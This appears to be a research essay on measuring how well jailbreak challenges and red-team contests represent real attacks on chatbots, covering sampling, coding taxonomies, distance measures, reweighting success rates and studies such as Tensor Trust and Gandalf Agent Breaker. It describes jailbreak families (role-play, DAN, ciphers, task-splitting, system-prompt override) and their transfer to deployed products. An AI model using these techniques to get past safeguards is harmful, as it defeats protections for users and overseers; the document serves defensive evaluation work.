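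The developer could estimate the detection rates by having a red team send known attacks through the live service and counting how many its monitoring flags. Real attackers may take more care than the red team to avoid notice, so the detection rates for their attacks could be lower.

False alarms also distort the record. A security professional testing a client's network may send the same requests as a criminal who falsely claims to have the client's permission. When real attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber them, so people have to review a sample of what each detector flags before counting the flags as attacks. Verifying legitimate users can help with cyber work. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends higher-risk requests that could serve either attack or defence through a verification programme for defenders.

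### Estimating what the record leaves out

A random audit of unflagged traffic is the most direct way to find attacks that monitoring missed, because it doesn't depend on knowing what they look like. Suppose a provider has 990,000 unflagged conversations, and reviewers read a random 5,000 and find three attacks. This suggests that monitoring missed about 594 in total, though with so few found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 1,740. The audit shows that the record is incomplete, but three attacks are too few to estimate the mix of attack families among those missed.

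The audit is more efficient if reviewers read a larger share of the conversations where attacks are more likely. The provider could read one in 20 of the conversations that contain long encoded passages or come from newly opened accounts, and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each attack found in the first group would then count as 20 attacks, and each one in the second as 1,000. Reviewers must still read some of the unremarkable conversations, or the audit will rely on the same assumptions as the detectors. They also need to review linked accounts together to catch tasks split between them.

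Several detectors that work in different ways will miss fewer attacks than one, and the overlap between the attacks they flag helps to estimate how many they all missed. Figures from WildChat illustrate this, although they concern toxic content rather than attacks. The Detoxify classifier flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one of the tools had flagged and found that most were toxic.

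Detoxify caught 3.73 ÷ 6.05, or 62%, of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. If it caught the same share of all toxic messages, the total would be

*8.12% ÷ 0.62 = about 13%*

The two tools together flagged 10.46%, so by this estimate they both missed a further 2.7% of all messages. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some of the animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

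The estimate assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently and raise no false alarms. But two text classifiers tend to catch the same obvious messages and miss the same disguised ones, which makes their overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Pairing a text classifier with victim reports or a detector based on account behaviour would come closer to meeting the independence assumption.

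If nobody knows a detection rate, the organiser should use a range. Suppose the provider in the earlier example is confident that it catches 80% of role-play attacks but can only estimate that it catches 10% to 40% of splitting attacks. The 200 recorded splitting attacks represent between 500 and 2,000 real ones, so splitting makes up between 33% and 67% of all attacks. The organiser can compare the challenge with the attack mix at each end of this range. If the conclusion changes, the organiser needs a better estimate of the detection rate, and a larger challenge won't help.

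### Privacy and access

Outsiders can't run these checks, which require unflagged traffic as well as recorded attacks, and public data don't fill the gap. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) knew of no large public corpus of real adversarial traffic as of July. Kaur treats LMSYS-Chat-1M as a sample of ordinary use and considers building an adversarial corpus more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

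A dataset published two months later does little to meet this need. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. The servers recorded 290,887 interactions over 84 days, and the researchers released a version of the data with identities obscured. Almost 80% of the interactions only asked for information about the service or its models. Just 19 contained toxic prompts of the kind that test a model's safeguards.

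Visitors had less need for jailbreaks on these servers than on a commercial chatbot. They made 501 requests to download models that someone had already modified not to refuse, and a person who can install such a model has little reason to jailbreak another. The decoys also gave simple or fixed replies without running a real model, so anyone who wanted a harmful answer would probably have left quickly. The data are useful for studying attacks on exposed servers, but they can't serve as a reference for a challenge on a hosted chatbot.

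Publishing a developer's attack logs would release working jailbreaks and the private conversations of people who never agreed to publication, including some whom a detector wrongly flagged. Removing names isn't enough to protect these people. Zhao and colleagues stripped personal details from WildChat and scrambled the internet addresses they released, but they acknowledge that researchers could still use these addresses, together with browser information, to link one person's conversations.

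An organiser needs that kind of link to count attackers and follow campaigns, but it also makes people easier to identify, since ten conversations reveal more about someone than one does. Asking for consent solves the ethical problem but brings back the sampling problem, because offenders are unlikely to agree.

Access through a trusted third party could avoid the worst problems of both approaches. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep private test sets under controlled access, and a similar arrangement could work for attack logs. The logs would stay on the provider's servers. Vetted outside reviewers would draw the audit sample, sort the attacks into families and report only totals, so no one would have to publish a conversation or a working prompt. The reviewers could withhold any total small enough to identify someone. A challenge organiser mostly needs the number of attacks and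 attackers in each family, by goal, and an estimate of how many the monitoring missed.

An outside body has no product to defend, so its finding that a challenge resembled real misuse would be more credible than a provider's own. If several providers gave it access, it could also connect the parts of a campaign that used several models, which a single provider can't do. OpenAI's reports suggest that such campaigns are common enough to matter.

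Such access increases the risk of a leak, because more people read private conversations, and users may object even if the reviewers publish nothing. The provider would also control what the reviewers could see. For example, if it deletes ordinary conversations sooner than flagged ones, the reviewers cannot audit unflagged traffic later. The provider and the reviewers would therefore have to agree on the sampling before the study period begins, so that the provider can set aside a random share of its traffic before any of it is deleted.

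## Comparing the two samples and correcting for the difference

An organiser who has a challenge log and a reference sample can compare them in a fixed order: choose a unit, remove duplicates, code both samples with one taxonomy, check that the coders agree, then measure coverage and, finally, distance. The organiser can then try to correct the challenge's success rate, although some data don't allow this.

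In a hypothetical example, a chatbot provider has 1,000 attacks from a challenge and 1,000 from its own traffic. It has already adjusted the traffic sample for the attacks its monitoring misses.

| Attack family | Challenge attacks | Share of challenge | Share in the wild | Challenge successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 400 | 40% | 60% | 4 | 1% |
| Encoding | 550 | 55% | 5% | 11 | 2% |
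| Task-splitting | 50 | 5% | 35% | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 25 | 2.5% |

The raw rate of 2.5% is a poor guide to real use because the most effective attack family is seven times as common there as in the challenge.

### Choosing what to count

The organiser can count attempts, campaigns or distinct techniques. A technique is one recognisable method within a family, such as a particular role-play template. Counting attempts shows how much hostile traffic a product receives, counting campaigns shows how often attackers reach their goals, and counting techniques shows how varied the challenge's attacks were.

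Kaur argues that trials should be counted by campaign when attackers adapt. An expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting each probe separately makes the sample look a hundred times larger than it is.

Both samples need the same unit, and the source with less information often limits which unit is possible. A provider that can link conversations can count campaigns, but forum posts can only be used to compare the variety of attacks, not their frequency.

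In the example, each campaign counts as one attack. Some attackers start with role-play and switch to encoding, so the provider labels each campaign by the family used in most of its attempts. It should assign the label without looking at the outcome, because labelling successful campaigns by the attempt that finally worked would make families that people try last look more effective than they are.

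### Removing duplicates

A program can find exact copies after standardising capitals and spacing. Finding near-copies requires a rule, such as treating two attacks as the same technique if they differ only in the forbidden request. The organiser should apply the same rule to both samples, because a rule that groups more attacks together in one sample would make that sample look less varied.

Whether to merge copied attacks depends on what the organiser is counting. If 300 people paste the same role-play prompt into a chatbot, 300 campaigns took place, and deleting 299 of them would make role-play look rarer than it is. An organiser counting campaigns should merge one person's repeated submissions towards the same goal but keep copies by different people. When counting techniques, the organiser should treat all 300 as one. Recording which attacks share a template or an author helps, because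 those links affect the margin of error calculated later.

### One taxonomy for both samples

Labels from different taxonomies rarely match one to one. *SoK* (2026) compares the categories of PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt-injection attacks, with those of MLCommons. Attacks in the MLCommons category for role-play and templates can belong under either pretext or persona in PIAtlas. MLCommons also has a category for prompts found by automated search, but PIAtlas has no equivalent because that category describes how someone found an attack rather than how the attack works. An organiser would have to reread many attacks to convert one set of labels into the other, so they might as well code both samples afresh.

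The taxonomy used in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 is a reasonable starting point. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, explain how they built it. They drafted a few broad families, tried to place attacks from research papers and practitioners' collections in them, and revised the definitions until each attack fitted exactly one place. The result has four families:

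| Family | How the attack works |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or characters of a request but keeps its meaning |
| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in a code, unusual characters or a structured format |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules, or gives it a persona |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges harmless and harmful parts within one message |

The published diagram of the taxonomy gives a prevalence value for each of its 17 mechanisms. These values describe how often each mechanism appeared in the evidence Maple and colleagues used to build the taxonomy, so an organiser can't treat them as shares of real attacks. The team also excluded one of the benchmark's 12 attacks because the grader could not handle it, which left published results for seven of the taxonomy's eight categories and at most 11 of its 17 mechanisms.

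The taxonomy covers only attacks that fit in a single text message. Maple and colleagues leave out gradual escalation and other attacks over several turns, as well as indirect prompt injection. The v1.0 benchmark also excludes images and tool-using agents. The taxonomy covers task-splitting when the fragments are all in one message, but not when they are spread over several messages or accounts.

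This omission could make the provider's corrected success rate much too low. If every splitting attack in the example used several messages, coders who followed the taxonomy would drop them all. Role-play would then make up 42% of the remaining challenge attacks and 92% of the remaining real ones. The corrected success rate would fall from 7.7% to 1.1%, but the distance between the two mixes, on the first measure defined below, would still be about 0.5, so the provider could not tell from it that anything was missing. The provider therefore needs to add families for the attacks that the taxonomy leaves out.

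MLCommons also assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism and sets aside attacks that have none. This makes the shares add up to 100%, but many attacks combine several methods. The 1,364 conversations in *Guarding the Guardrails* had 2,296 family labels in total. Combinations may also be more effective. Two techniques that give the model conflicting goals succeeded in 6 of the 20 conversations that used both (30%), compared with 11.9% for their family as a whole. Twenty conversations are too few to be sure of the difference, but it is large enough to justify recording every family an attack uses. The organiser can then treat common combinations as separate families.

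A label for plain requests is also useful, since 110 conversations in that challenge used no technique and seven of them succeeded. Another is useful for attacks that fit no other category, because a large number of them in a comparison with real misuse shows that the taxonomy is out of date. MLCommons avoids catch-all categories, which makes sense for a benchmark that has to generate attacks of each kind.

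### Coding blind and checking agreement

Coders who know that an attack came from a contest may expect it to be clever and label it that way. The organiser should shuffle the two samples together and remove usernames, dates, contest instructions and any sign of whether the attack worked. Some clues will remain, such as a forbidden request that appears only in the challenge. The organiser can mask that request if coders can still tell how the attack works without it.

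Two people should then code the same attacks independently. They can start with a pilot batch, discuss their disagreements and rewrite unclear definitions. After that, the definitions should stay fixed, and the coders should measure their agreement on attacks they haven't discussed.

Raw agreement is misleading because two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

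*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

In the provider's pooled samples, 50% of the attacks use role-play, 30% use encoding and 20% use splitting. Two coders who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If the real coders agree on 90% of attacks, kappa is (0.90 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

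Coding errors can noticeably change the corrected success rate even when kappa is high. If the coders mistook 5% of role-play attacks for splitting attacks in both samples, 20 weak attacks would be added to the challenge's 50 splitting attacks, lowering that family's success rate from 20% to about 14.6%. The corrected success rate would then fall from 7.7% to 6.2%. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each attack family, with extra checks on any family that is rare in the challenge but common in the wild.

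In the v1.0 benchmark, Maple and colleagues measured whether nine reviewers agreed about which of 40 responses were harmful, and the agreement score was 0.88. That score is not evidence that reviewers would agree about an attack's mechanism.

A language model could do the coding much more cheaply, but its labels need the same check. *Guarding the Guardrails* had GPT-5 name the techniques in 91 successful conversations, without seeing the target model's final reply. At the family level, GPT-5 found on average 22% of the labels that people had assigned, and 26% when given the taxonomy. Newer models may do better, which an organiser can test by having people code a few hundred attacks from each sample and comparing their labels with the model's.

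### Coverage in both directions

In the example, the challenge covers all three real attack families, but its coverage is lower when the organiser divides the families into techniques. If the challenge produced 60 techniques and the reference sample contains 50, with 20 appearing in both, the challenge covers 40% of the real techniques.

The organiser should also weight coverage by how often each technique appears in real attacks. If the 20 shared techniques account for 900 of the 1,000 real attacks, the challenge covers 90% of real attacks but only 40% of real techniques. That might satisfy a provider worried about everyday fraud, but one worried about a rare catastrophe should look closely at the other 30 techniques.

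The reverse comparison measures how much of the challenge resembles known misuse. In this case, 20 of the challenge's 60 techniques also appear in the wild. The other 40 could be products of the contest's rules and prizes, attacks that monitoring missed, or methods that criminals haven't adopted yet. The organiser shouldn't discard them, because a technique seen only in the contest today may spread once someone publishes it. The organiser should also note whether each one would work outside the contest, for instance without the instant grading that participants had.

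### Total variation distance

Coverage ignores proportions, so the next step is to measure how far apart the two mixes are. The simplest measure is total variation distance:

*TV = ½ × Σ |c_f − w_f|*

Here *c_f* is family *f*'s share of the challenge, *w_f* is its share in the wild, and the bars mean absolute value. The provider's differences are 20, 50 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 1.0, so the distance is half of that, or 0.5. Half the challenge's attacks would have to change family to match the mix in the wild. A distance of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means the samples have no family in common.

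Small samples can look far apart by chance. Two samples of 100 attacks, drawn from the same mix of 17 equally common mechanisms, would be about 0.2 apart on average. To allow for this, the organiser can pool the attacks, split them at random into two groups many times, and see how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the real samples.

The mix alone can't change the success rate by more than the distance multiplied by the gap between the most and least successful families. For the provider, that limit is 0.5 × 19, or 9.5 percentage points. The gap was wider in the MLCommons v1.0 results, where average rates ranged from 12.0% for the least successful category to 35.7% for role-play and templates. The systems gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the plain requests, so the least successful category added only 0.9 percentage points.

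### Maximum mean discrepancy

Total variation distance treats any two families as equally different. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can take account of degrees of similarity, and it can work directly on text. It needs a kernel, a function *k* that scores how alike two attacks are. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives the squared distance in a form that is easy to interpret:

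*MMD² = average k within the challenge + average k within the wild − 2 × average k between them*

MMD² is above zero when attacks resemble others from their own source more, on average, than they resemble attacks from the other source. A simple kernel gives 1 to two attacks from the same family and 0 to any other pair. With this kernel, the provider's average similarity is 0.465 within the challenge, 0.485 within the wild and 0.285 between them, so MMD² is 0.38. A more detailed kernel might give 0.5 to two role-play attacks that use different templates.

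The kernel determines a set of functions that score each attack. MMD can be equivalently defined as the largest difference in average score between the two sources under any of these functions, which is where its name comes from. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate that allows samples of different sizes and leaves out comparisons of an attack with itself.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. The simple kernel above would give an MMD of zero for two samples with the same family shares, even if one contained crude attacks and the other expert ones. Mathematicians call a kernel "characteristic" if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But even a characteristic kernel can detect only differences in the data the organiser gives it, so a kernel applied only to each attack's first message can't detect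 a task split over later ones.

### The classifier two-sample test

The organiser can also train a program to guess which sample an attack came from. If the program does better than chance on attacks it hasn't seen, the samples differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes five steps:

1. Label each attack by its source, with equal numbers from both.
2. Shuffle the attacks and divide them into a training set and a test set.
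3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

With 1,000 test attacks, guessing would give an accuracy above about 52.6% only one time in 20. This follows from the approximation in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), where accuracy under guessing has a variance of 1/(4n) for n test attacks. The paper also notes that the test is unsuitable for small samples, because it measures accuracy on only part of the data, and that it can miss real differences, because accuracy can only change in discrete steps.

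In the example, a classifier given only each attack's family would do best by labelling encoding attacks "challenge" and everything else "wild", which would be right 75% of the time. A classifier given the full text might reach 95%, perhaps because contest entries mention the same few forbidden requests or because real users make more typing errors. High accuracy proves that the samples differ, but the organiser still has to find out whether the difference affects the safeguards. Training one classifier on the coded families and another on the text helps to separate differences that affect the safeguards from those that don't.

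Near-copies can also inflate the accuracy. If a participant's template appears in both the training and test sets, the classifier can simply recognise it. The organiser should keep all attacks that share an author or template in the same set.

### Benchmarks compared with ordinary chats

Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from the public chat log LMSYS-Chat-1M. One method compared the words in each text, giving more weight to rare ones. The other used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The benchmarks' prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to users' queries was 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and another distance measure also separated the benchmarks from the queries.

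Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant range of prompts. The similarity scores fit this conclusion better than the distances do. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and the benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.020 from ordinary queries. If the two benchmarks were largely redundant, they should be much closer to each other than to ordinary queries.

The comparison also can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, so a benchmark of attacks should look different from their questions. Kaur notes that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use yet close to real attack traffic, as its designers intend. An organiser who compares a challenge with a general chat log will have the same problem, because a large distance might mean only that participants followed the instructions.

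### Why similar text can hide different techniques

Text similarity measures can reflect an attacker's goal rather than the technique used. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), like MLCommons, treats goal and technique as independent. A role-play request for a scam letter shares "bank", "account" and "urgent" with a task-splitting attack for the same letter. It may share very few words with a role-play request about a weapon, even though the safeguard has to resist the same trick in both role-play requests.

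A challenge about chemical weapons could therefore look very different from everyday fraud even if both used the same techniques in the same proportions, and a challenge about fraud could look similar to real misuse while missing its main technique. Encoding can also make similar requests look different, because two requests in different codes may have no words in common. Long templates can make different requests look alike, because a page of identical role-play may outweigh a one-line request.

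The organiser can test a similarity measure before relying on it, using one set of pairs of attacks that share a technique but not a topic, and another set that share a topic but not a technique. If the second set scores as more similar, the measure mainly tracks topic. The organiser can then compare only attacks on the same topic, replace the forbidden request with a placeholder, or compare the coded attack families instead of the text.

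### Reweighting the success rate

To correct the mix, the provider gives each challenge attack a weight equal to its family's share in the wild divided by its share of the challenge. Role-play attacks get 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Encoding attacks get about 0.09 and splitting attacks get 7. This gives the same result as the earlier formula for the real-world success rate:

*(0.60 × 1%) + (0.05 × 2%) + (0.35 × 20%) = 7.7%*

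The corrected rate is 7.7%, about three times the raw 2.5%. It is also much less certain, because 7 of the 7.7 percentage points come from 50 splitting attacks, ten of which succeeded. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 12%. If the challenge had collected 350 splitting attacks with the same success rate, the interval would shrink to about 6% to 9%, but collecting another thousand encoding attacks instead would barely change it.

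The effective sample size puts a number on this loss of precision:

*effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)*

For the provider, this is 1,000² ÷ 3,355, or about 298, meaning that the 1,000 weighted attacks give an estimate about as precise as 298 attacks drawn at random from the real mix. The formula assumes that results vary equally in every family, but here the family with the largest weight also has the most variable results. Accounting for this lowers the equivalent to about 177 attacks.

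Multiple attacks by the same person reduce the precision further. The correction Kaur applies to benchmarks with many similar prompts also works here. It divides the sample size by *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the average number of attacks in a group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. If 100 participants each contributed ten attacks and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The effective sample size falls from 298 to about 157, and the interval for the real rate widens to about 2% to 13%.

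Capping large weights makes the estimate more stable but can also make it wrong. With a maximum weight of 3, the effective sample size would rise to about 472 and the estimate would fall to 4.6%, mostly because splitting would again get too little weight.

Large weights also magnify grading errors. If the grader wrongly marks one failed splitting attack as successful, the corrected rate rises by 0.7 percentage points, while the same error on an encoding attack adds less than 0.01. The provider should have people regrade all 50 splitting attacks before moving on to the other families.

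Correcting the rate with published error figures is risky. When Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons v1.0 benchmark's automated grader against human labels, it flagged 83.6% of harmful responses and 37.9% of harmless ones as harmful. At those rates, it should have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses to attacks, but it flagged only 18.65%. Its error rates on those responses must therefore have been different, perhaps because more of them were obvious refusals.

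As in the earlier chatbot example, correcting the mix of attacks doesn't correct for participants being better than real attackers at each kind of attack. If participants were twice as successful as real attackers in every family, the true rate would be 3.85% instead of 7.7%. Splitting each family by goal, skill or number of attempts can reduce this error, but it leaves fewer attacks in each group, and some groups may be empty.

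The estimate also depends on the real shares. If the provider is unsure how much splitting its monitoring misses, it can try a range of shares for splitting. If splitting makes up 20% of real attacks and the other two families stay in their original proportions, the corrected rate is 4.9%. At 50%, it is 10.5%.

### When a whole family is missing

Reweighting can't recover a family that the challenge excluded. Suppose the provider had imposed a turn limit that removed task-splitting. Role-play and encoding would still contribute 0.7 percentage points to the real success rate, but the challenge would contain no evidence about the other 35% of attacks. Their success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%:

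*lowest possible rate = 0.7% + (0.35 × 0%) = 0.7%*

*highest possible rate = 0.7% + (0.35 × 100%) = 35.7%*

A larger challenge under the same rules wouldn't narrow these bounds. Similarly, Kaur argues that a benchmark result with no harmful answers puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless we assume a link between the benchmark and real use.

Scaling up the results for the families the provider tested gives 0.7 ÷ 0.65, or 1.1%, which is a fair estimate for role-play and encoding attacks together. It is only a reasonable estimate for all attacks if splitting succeeds about as often as those two families, and in this example that assumption would be badly wrong.

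The bounds still support a claim that fewer than half of real attacks succeed, but not a claim that fewer than 5% do. For the overall rate to stay below 5%, splitting attacks would have to succeed less than 12.3% of the time, because (5 − 0.7) ÷ 0.35 is about 12.3. The provider could check that with a small separate test that has no turn limit.

Outside evidence can also narrow the range, provided the organiser states it as an assumption. If earlier tests suggest that splitting works at least as often as encoding, the lower bound rises to 1.4%. If experts are confident that splitting works less than half the time, the upper bound falls to 18.2%.

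### Good–Turing: how much was unseen

The provider can place bounds on splitting because it knows that the family exists. For techniques nobody has recorded, it needs a different kind of estimate. The Good–Turing method uses techniques that appeared exactly once:

*share of attacks using unseen techniques ≈ techniques seen once ÷ total attacks*

If 40 of the challenge's 60 techniques appeared exactly once among its 1,000 attacks, the unseen share is about 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. This is because an attack picked at random from the log has a 4% chance of being the only example of its technique, in which case the technique would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999 attacks. The next attack to arrive should use a new technique about as often.

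The 4% is a share of future attacks, not of techniques, so it could come from one unseen technique that people use fairly often or from hundreds that they rarely use.

The estimate also applies only to more attacks from the same source. New challenge entries would face the same rules, so if a turn limit excludes multi-message attacks, the 4% doesn't include them. To estimate how much real misuse it hasn't seen, a provider should apply the formula to the reference sample, though the result will still cover only attacks that its monitoring could record.

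The method assumes that attacks arrive independently, but participants copy public prompts and one another. A technique that would have appeared once may appear five times, which lowers the estimate of the unseen share. Prizes for novelty raise the estimate by encouraging one-off attacks, and inconsistent coders raise it when they give a familiar technique a new name.

### Capture–recapture: how many techniques exist

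Capture–recapture, the method used above to estimate how much toxic content two detectors both missed, can also estimate the total number of techniques. The challenge has 60 and the reference sample has 50, with 20 in both. The reference sample therefore contains a third of the techniques found in the challenge. If it contains a third of all techniques, the total is

*60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150*

The two samples together contain 90 different techniques, which leaves about 60 that appear in neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 110 to 185.

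The two samples are not independent if participants read the same forums as real attackers. Copying from those forums makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Suppose 10 of the 20 shared techniques entered the challenge only because participants copied them from public posts. Without copying, the challenge would have had 50 techniques and an overlap of 10, and the estimate would have been 250.

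The challenge's rules can bias the estimate by excluding some techniques. The formula can still work if the reference sample is equally likely to catch every technique, but monitoring tends to miss attacks that spread over several conversations. Suppose 15 of the 50 real techniques need several messages, which the challenge banned. The estimated total for single-message techniques is then 60 × 35 ÷ 20, or 105. If monitoring catches only one in six of the multi-message techniques, there are about 90 of those, and the true total is about 195 rather than the 150 the formula gives. Novelty prizes can instead make the estimate too high by filling the challenge with techniques that real attackers rarely use, which reduces the overlap.

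The provider can check the estimates against new data. If the Good–Turing figure for the reference sample is 4%, about four of the next 100 real attacks should use a technique not in the sample. If coders find 15, the sample is missing much more than estimated, and the provider should collect more real attacks before correcting any success rate.

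## What published comparisons have found

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between a public challenge's attacks and real attacks on the same product, so the available evidence is indirect. Some papers break down a single collection of attacks by family. Others test whether attacks still work outside the setting that produced them, or whether a defence trained on one set of attacks can stop another.

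### What students tried and what specialists submitted

For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They worked in groups on nine tasks. Three were to draw out gender bias, ethnic bias or private information, and three were to get the model to invent facts or give advice that could cause physical or other harm. The last three were to make it break an arbitrary rule, reveal a secret word or disclose its system prompt. The students produced 1,364 conversations with about three attack prompts each, and 185 of the conversations (13.6%) succeeded.

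| Attack family | Share of conversations | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 51.0% | 56.8% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict (giving the model competing aims) | 45.7% | 40.0% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload (burying the request in a complicated task) | 21.2% | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 19.5% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning (misleading the model through earlier messages) | 14.5% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
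| Encoding and obfuscation | 10.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation (claiming special authority) | 7.3% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 3.7% | 6.5% | 23.5% |
| No technique | 8.1% | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most conversations combined several techniques. The success rates also depend on which tasks students used each family for. Attempts to make the model break an arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, so any family that students favoured on that task will look more effective than it was on other tasks.

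At least some of these attacks came from real use. Students tried versions of "Do Anything Now" in 22 conversations, and seven succeeded. This role-play prompt also circulated among WildChat's users.

A collection from more experienced attackers looks very different. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Claude models answer science questions while jailbroken. Its 28 jailbreaks came from submissions to Anthropic's bounty, British and American government testers, and academic papers. Nineteen (68%) used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role-play, prompt injection and machine-optimised text.

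The defences probably explain part of the difference. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from people attacking deployed safeguards, which at Anthropic include classifiers. Classifiers give attackers a reason to disguise their text. The students faced only the model's own training and, on some tasks, prohibitions in its system prompt.

The models' abilities matter too, because a cipher is useless if the model can't decode it. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Minerva-7B would probably have failed to decode many of these ciphers, so students who tried them had little reason to continue.

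The two collections also count different things. The students' log includes failures and repeated uses of the same idea, while the list of 28 includes each jailbreak only once. Zhu and colleagues chose their jailbreaks to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, not to reflect how often people use each one. Counting only the students' successes removes one of these differences, but encoding still accounts for just 7% of those successes.

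The contrast shows that the mix of attacks in one organised exercise can be a poor guide to the mix in another. Neither collection is a sample of real traffic, so the contrast doesn't show that skilled attackers generally prefer ciphers, or which collection is closer to real misuse. It would be a mistake for a provider to train its defences mainly on ciphers because they dominate the list of 28, or to ignore ciphers because students rarely used them.

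### What a released dataset leaves out

Outsiders usually see only the attacks that organisers choose to publish. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking Agent Backbones* how they selected attacks from Gandalf Agent Breaker, a game from the security company Lakera. In a trial of the game, 947 people attacked ten simulated AI agents. The organisers randomly assigned each player one of seven models so that players could not choose the weakest. They collected 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above the pass mark of 75 out of 100.

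The researchers then resubmitted every successful attack to all seven models and averaged each attack's scores. They kept the seven attacks with the highest averages for each agent at each of three levels of defence. This left 210 attacks for their benchmark, about 0.1% of the original collection.

Averaging across models favours attacks that work widely. An attack that always succeeded against one model and always failed against the other six would average only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would probably be dropped. Dropping it is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare many models, but the vulnerable model's provider would want to know about it.

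Lakera's public dataset leaves out the strongest attacks, both to limit misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the benchmark. The 210 selected attacks had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public data. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the 210 for their high scores. But a developer who tests a product with only the public data may still overestimate its safety, because those attacks average about a third of the score of the selected ones.

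Maple and colleagues go further and keep the MLCommons benchmark's attack set secret, for similar reasons. Outsiders can read the taxonomy and the results but can't check whether the attacks resemble those in real use.

Results from one set of attacks may also fail to predict results from another. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models with their 210 attacks and found that most models resisted better when they could reason before answering. They note that this contradicts Zou and colleagues' conclusion from the 2025 agent challenge. The two studies used different models, tasks and attacks, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

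### Trying a game's attacks on real applications

A more direct test is to take attacks from a game and try them on products. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) did this on a small scale. In its online game, each player guards a simulated bank account with written instructions that tell a model to say "access granted" only when someone enters a secret code. Other players try to get in without knowing the code. The researchers released 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct.

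The game's design affected which attacks became common. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), players could read the text and outcome of every attack on their own accounts. Toyer and colleagues found that players took successful attacks from this record and combined them with their own ideas. Most players began with direct requests, then switched to a particular role-play, and later to a trick that exploited a quirk of the game's model. The mix of attacks in any week therefore partly reflects which attacks players had recently suffered. Real attackers also copy one another, but they rarely see the full text of the latest attack that worked against them.

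Some of the attacks also had to satisfy rules that no real offender faces. The organisers restricted attacks on lower-ranked players, for example by banning vowels, to stop leading players from repeatedly robbing weak accounts.

To test attacks from the game on real products, the researchers asked for a joke about the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, which ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard all refused to give when asked directly. They combined three attacks with ten wordings of the request. One attack reliably got a joke from all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. The researchers picked these three because they had already shown promise on one wording, so a random attack from the game would probably have done worse.

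For more serious requests, the researchers had to write new prompts by hand, using techniques they had learned from the game. These prompts got dangerous instructions from two other products, Bing Chat and Notion AI. This is good evidence that a game can teach people methods that work elsewhere, but the trial can't show how often they transfer because the researchers chose the examples and adjusted them until they worked.

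They also looked for products whose system prompts an attacker could override only with the game's techniques, but found that they could usually override the prompts "with little effort". The trial therefore indicates that some game attacks work on real products, but that many real attackers in 2023 could have managed without them.

Tensor Trust's benchmark makes attacks appear to transfer better between models, partly because the researchers kept only pairs of attacks and defences where the attack beat at least two of three reference models. Attacks that pass this filter are more likely than others to work on a fourth model, so the benchmark probably overstates transfer. The injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues may also have overstated it.

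### Testing detectors on later attacks

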